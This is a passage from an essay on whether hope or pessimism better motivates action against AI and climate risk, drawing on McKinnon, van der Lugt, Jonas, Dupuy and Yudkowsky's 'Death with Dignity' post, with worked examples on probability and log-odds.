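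McKinnon uses this definition to argue against despair about personal efforts to fight climate change, which can come from believing that nothing one does will make a difference. She replies with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. A thousand switches control a torture machine, and each increases the current so little that the victim supposedly can't feel the change. But he feels no pain when all the switches are off and terrible pain when they are all on, so at least one of them must make a difference he can feel. McKinnon argues that one person's emissions could make a difference to the climate in the same way, and since nobody knows whose, she thinks each of us has grounds for hope.

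People can also despair because they believe they are unable to do what is necessary. McKinnon answers this with the philosopher David Estlund's account of ability: someone can do something if they would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up, even if they can't bring themselves to try. Estlund imagines people queuing up to ask whether their selfishness excuses them from a moral duty. If it doesn't excuse the first person, it doesn't excuse anyone else, even if the queue contains everyone on Earth. This is a good reply to someone who says that human nature excuses people from restraining AI, but it doesn't make people any more likely to restrain it.

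The main weakness in McKinnon's argument is that possibility is a very low standard. A lottery ticket could make me rich, but that isn't much of a reason to buy one. McKinnon treats the belief that success is extremely unlikely as a form of despair, but someone who believes this already accepts that success is possible. To decide whether to act, they need a rough idea of how likely their action is to help and how much good it would do.

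For example, suppose a government will regulate AI once enough people write to it, and the number required is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100,000. If 50,000 other people write, my letter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the one that triggers regulation. That chance could easily justify the cost of a stamp. But Kagan's argument depends on our knowing that the thousand switches together cause pain. If the government would ignore any number of letters, mine can't make a difference, and a fatalist thinks that every joint action on AI is like this. McKinnon's argument can encourage people who think their own contribution is too small, but it can't refute fatalism.

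Some philosophers are more sympathetic to despair. *In Defence of Despair about Climate Breakdown* challenges what it describes as the usual view among philosophers, that despair about the climate is irrational. McKean (2024), in *How to Blow Up Climate Despair*, asks whether people need hope to take political action. McKinnon herself accepts that someone could despair of reaching a goal but keep trying because she had promised a loved one, now dead, never to give up.

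### Pessimists who carry on

Mara van der Lugt, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, thinks pessimists can make particularly good activists. In *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025), she argues that people who warn against pessimism are usually worried about fatalism. Setbacks easily discourage activists who need to feel that victory is near. Pessimists expect setbacks, so they may be able to continue for longer. This is plausible, but testing it would require following optimistic and pessimistic activists for several years.

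Van der Lugt calls hope that expects success "green" and hope that doesn't "blue". Blue hope rests partly on uncertainty, because nobody knows enough about the future to rule out a good surprise, and partly on duty, because some things are worth doing even if they fail. One of her examples is the 1943 Warsaw ghetto uprising, in which Jewish fighters resisted the Nazis with almost no chance of winning. She considers the revolt justified "for reasons of justice, dignity, and solidarity, if not victory", according to New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*.

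*Hope Without God?*, a critical review in First Things, objects that hopeful pessimism is a contradiction. It argues that if it is too late to limit global warming, hoping to do so is irrational, and if it isn't too late, the hope may come true and so is no longer pessimistic. The first half of this objection is right about anyone who hopes for what she believes is impossible. The second half is wrong, because someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 82 percent is pessimistic but can still hope that it won't happen.

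Van der Lugt's appeal to duty fits some AI risks better than others. She says that people will have a duty to prevent what suffering they can even after the climate has passed a point of no return. The same reasoning applies to job losses, because some help for redundant workers is better than none. But if a superintelligence kills everyone, there will be nobody left to help. People could still have been right to resist it, as the ghetto fighters were right to resist the Nazis, but they would have achieved much less than people who made a bad outcome less severe.

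Van der Lugt draws on the political theorist Joshua Foa Dienstag, whose book *Pessimism* (2006) presents pessimism as a guide to conduct. Dienstag's pessimists reject the idea that history naturally brings progress. In his view they expect nothing, not even the worst, which frees them to act without depending on a future reward. Albert Camus belongs to this tradition. The doctor in his novel *The Plague* calls the epidemic a never-ending defeat but keeps treating his patients. According to The Irish Times' *Forget hope. Be a hopeful pessimist instead* (2025), van der Lugt describes Camus's philosophy of action as "stripped from any confidence of victory".

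Dienstag's pessimist expects nothing, and so has no basis for choosing what to do. To decide whether to work on a treaty or on safety research, a person has to estimate what each would achieve. If she refuses to make forecasts, she will still choose one, but she will rely on guesses she hasn't examined. Dienstag's model of a pessimist is Don Quixote, who keeps setting out on adventures however badly they go. Such perseverance can do harm if nobody checks the results. Early in the novel, Don Quixote stops a farmer from beating a servant boy and rides away pleased with himself, and the farmer then beats the boy much harder.

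Hope can also become an excuse for doing nothing. Someone who hopes that engineers will learn to control superintelligence may just wait for them to do it. In an earlier essay, *Pessimism*, van der Lugt makes a similar complaint about optimists, arguing that people who are sure everything will turn out well have no more reason to act than people who are sure it won't. Hope without expectation doesn't solve this problem by itself, since people hope for good weather without doing anything about it. McKinnon's definition doesn't require someone who hopes to try as well.

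The philosopher Darrel Moellendorf has a partial answer. *Climate Hope*, a La Vie des idées review of his work, explains that he wants hope to rest on "hope-makers", which are evidence that a good outcome is possible and also make it more likely. A reliable way to inspect data centres would be a hope-maker for an agreement on AI. If the man waiting for the engineers looked for hope-makers, he would have something to check and perhaps something to help build.

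### Two uses of a dark forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that when a technology's effects are vast and uncertain, people should give the prophecy of doom more weight than the prophecy of bliss, because they can manage without a technological paradise but can't recover from extinction. He argued that people may gamble with what is theirs, but that nobody has the right to gamble with the existence of humanity.

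Jonas also believed that fear can teach people what they value. *Heurystyka strachu* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) explains his view that we recognise what matters when we see that it is at stake. For instance, someone who imagines a world in which AI makes every important decision may realise how much she cares about making her own.

Someone who prophesies doom in order to prevent it hopes to be wrong. Claremont Review of Books' *technology philosophy and faith* quotes Jonas as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" and that it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. According to the summary published with his *The Heuristics of Fear*, Jonas wanted to be "a Cassandra in reverse". In Greek myth, Cassandra foretold disasters accurately and nobody believed her. Jonas wanted people to believe his warnings and prevent the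 disasters.

Jonas's rule could easily lead to excessive caution, because almost any new technology might cause a catastrophe. Suppose a medical technology would save a million lives but had a one in a billion chance of killing all eight billion people. The expected number of deaths is only eight, so banning it would be a terrible mistake if we count only people alive today. Jonas could seriously reply that extinction would also prevent all future generations, but that reasoning would justify blocking useful inventions over even less probable catastrophes. The rule is more reasonable for AI, since most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the risk far above one in a billion.

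Jonas's rule of preferring the darker prophecy is also hard to apply when both choices come with a prophecy of doom. Some people fear that developing AI will lead to extinction, while others fear that stopping will let a dictatorship build it first. If both outcomes would be irreversible, we can't use the rule to choose between them and have to compare their probabilities.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy builds on Jonas but thinks that warnings often fail because people don't believe what they know. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he recalls Primo Levi's attempt to understand why many European Jews refused to believe in industrial extermination, even on the platform at Auschwitz-Birkenau. Levi quoted an old German saying that what is morally impossible cannot exist. More information doesn't overcome this kind of disbelief. In *The Precautionary Principle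 and Enlightened Doomsaying*, Dupuy (2013) argues that the usual precautionary principle is too weak for threats to human survival.

Dupuy's alternative, enlightened doomsaying, is to treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, then imagine looking back from it and asking what we could have done. Normally we picture many possible futures branching out from the present, and because some of them avoid the catastrophe, preventing it never seems quite urgent.

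This is paradoxical, because if people prevent the catastrophe, it wasn't fixed. Dupuy discusses the biblical story of Jonah, whom God told to announce the destruction of Nineveh. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah ran away because he foresaw that the people would repent and God would spare them, which would make Jonah look like a false prophet. Dupuy wants a prophecy that can remain true and still help prevent the disaster it foretells. He tries to do this by saying that the catastrophe is our destiny unless some accident intervenes.

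Many people who heard that an AI catastrophe was inevitable would understandably conclude that trying to prevent it was pointless. A conditional forecast, such as a 90 percent risk without an agreement and 5 percent with one, is less confusing and still sounds urgent. Dupuy could object that people don't take such figures seriously. But people can imagine looking back on a disaster without believing that it is inevitable. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a similar exercise to businesses, called a "premortem", in which a project's members imagine before it starts that it has failed and write down why.

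### Death with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The announcement was partly a joke, but he was serious about the pessimism. He wrote that humanity would not learn in time how to make powerful AI safe, and that people should therefore aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so people would gain dignity by making survival more likely, not by accepting death calmly.

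Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the odds always adds 1 to the log-odds, however low the odds were.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Odds after doubling | New chance | Gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
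| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | about 2% | about 1 percentage point |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | about 67% | about 17 percentage points |

Both changes are worth the same amount of dignity, but with eight billion lives at stake, the first saves about 78 million people in expectation and the second about 1.3 billion. Someone deciding how much time or money to give up should therefore use the gain in probability, which the decision formula p₀ − p₁ measures. Yudkowsky seems to agree, since he wrote that he had worked hardest when he thought humanity's chances were nearer 50 percent, where the same improvement in the odds makes a bigger difference.

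Progress on a long task is easier to see in log-odds than in probabilities. Starting from 1 percent, ten successive doublings of the odds would raise the chance of survival to about 91 percent. The first doubling would add only about one percentage point and the seventh about 17. The seventh would add that much only because of the six before it, so anyone who looked only at the first small gain might stop too early. This is encouraging only if further doublings are realistic.

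If two actions have the same starting point and known results, the probability of survival and its log-odds rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ when the results are uncertain. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent, and a risky plan is equally likely to raise it to 5 percent or lower it to 0.1 percent. The plan raises the overall chance to 2.55 percent, so it is worth trying if the aim is to survive. But it lowers the average log-odds from about −6.6 to −7.1, so someone maximising that average would reject a plan that more than doubles humanity's chances. Calculating the overall probability before converting it to log-odds avoids this mistake.

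Yudkowsky hoped that his approach would also protect people from wishful thinking. When things look hopeless, people are tempted to assume that some clever scheme will work, simply because everyone will die if it doesn't. He warned that people who do this rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, is planning for a world with a probability of only 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Her plan may be useless in the other 99.2 percent of cases. This is a practical argument for Clifford's side, because believing more than the evidence supports leads to bad plans.

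In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but finds his language depressing. "Dying with dignity" normally makes people think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Ladish prefers "play to your outs", a phrase from card games such as Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly looks for her "outs", the cards that could still win her the game, and plays as if she might draw one. She knows she will probably lose, but keeps trying to win until the game is over.

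Both writers want people to increase the chance of survival, so which phrase works better depends mostly on what motivates a particular person. Some readers may find it a relief to stop pretending that success is likely, while others can't work hard for a goal that sounds like death. Neither post includes a test of which group is larger.

Playing to your outs can go wrong if you are less doomed than you think. A card player might believe that only one card can win her the game, and risk everything on a 5 percent chance of drawing it. Playing cautiously and waiting for her opponent to make a mistake would have given her a 20 percent chance. Exaggerated pessimism about AI could similarly lead people to take reckless gambles. Ladish admits that the real world is much more complicated than a card game, and that people may have to spend most of their time looking for outs. He also rejects violent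 schemes, because most of them are stupid and unlikely to work.

MIRI kept working after Yudkowsky's post. In a 2024 strategy update, it said that policy and communications would probably become higher priorities than research, and Yudkowsky and Soares published their book the following year. The people who stayed may have been unusually persistent, but they show that people can be almost certain of failure and still change plans to find something that might work.
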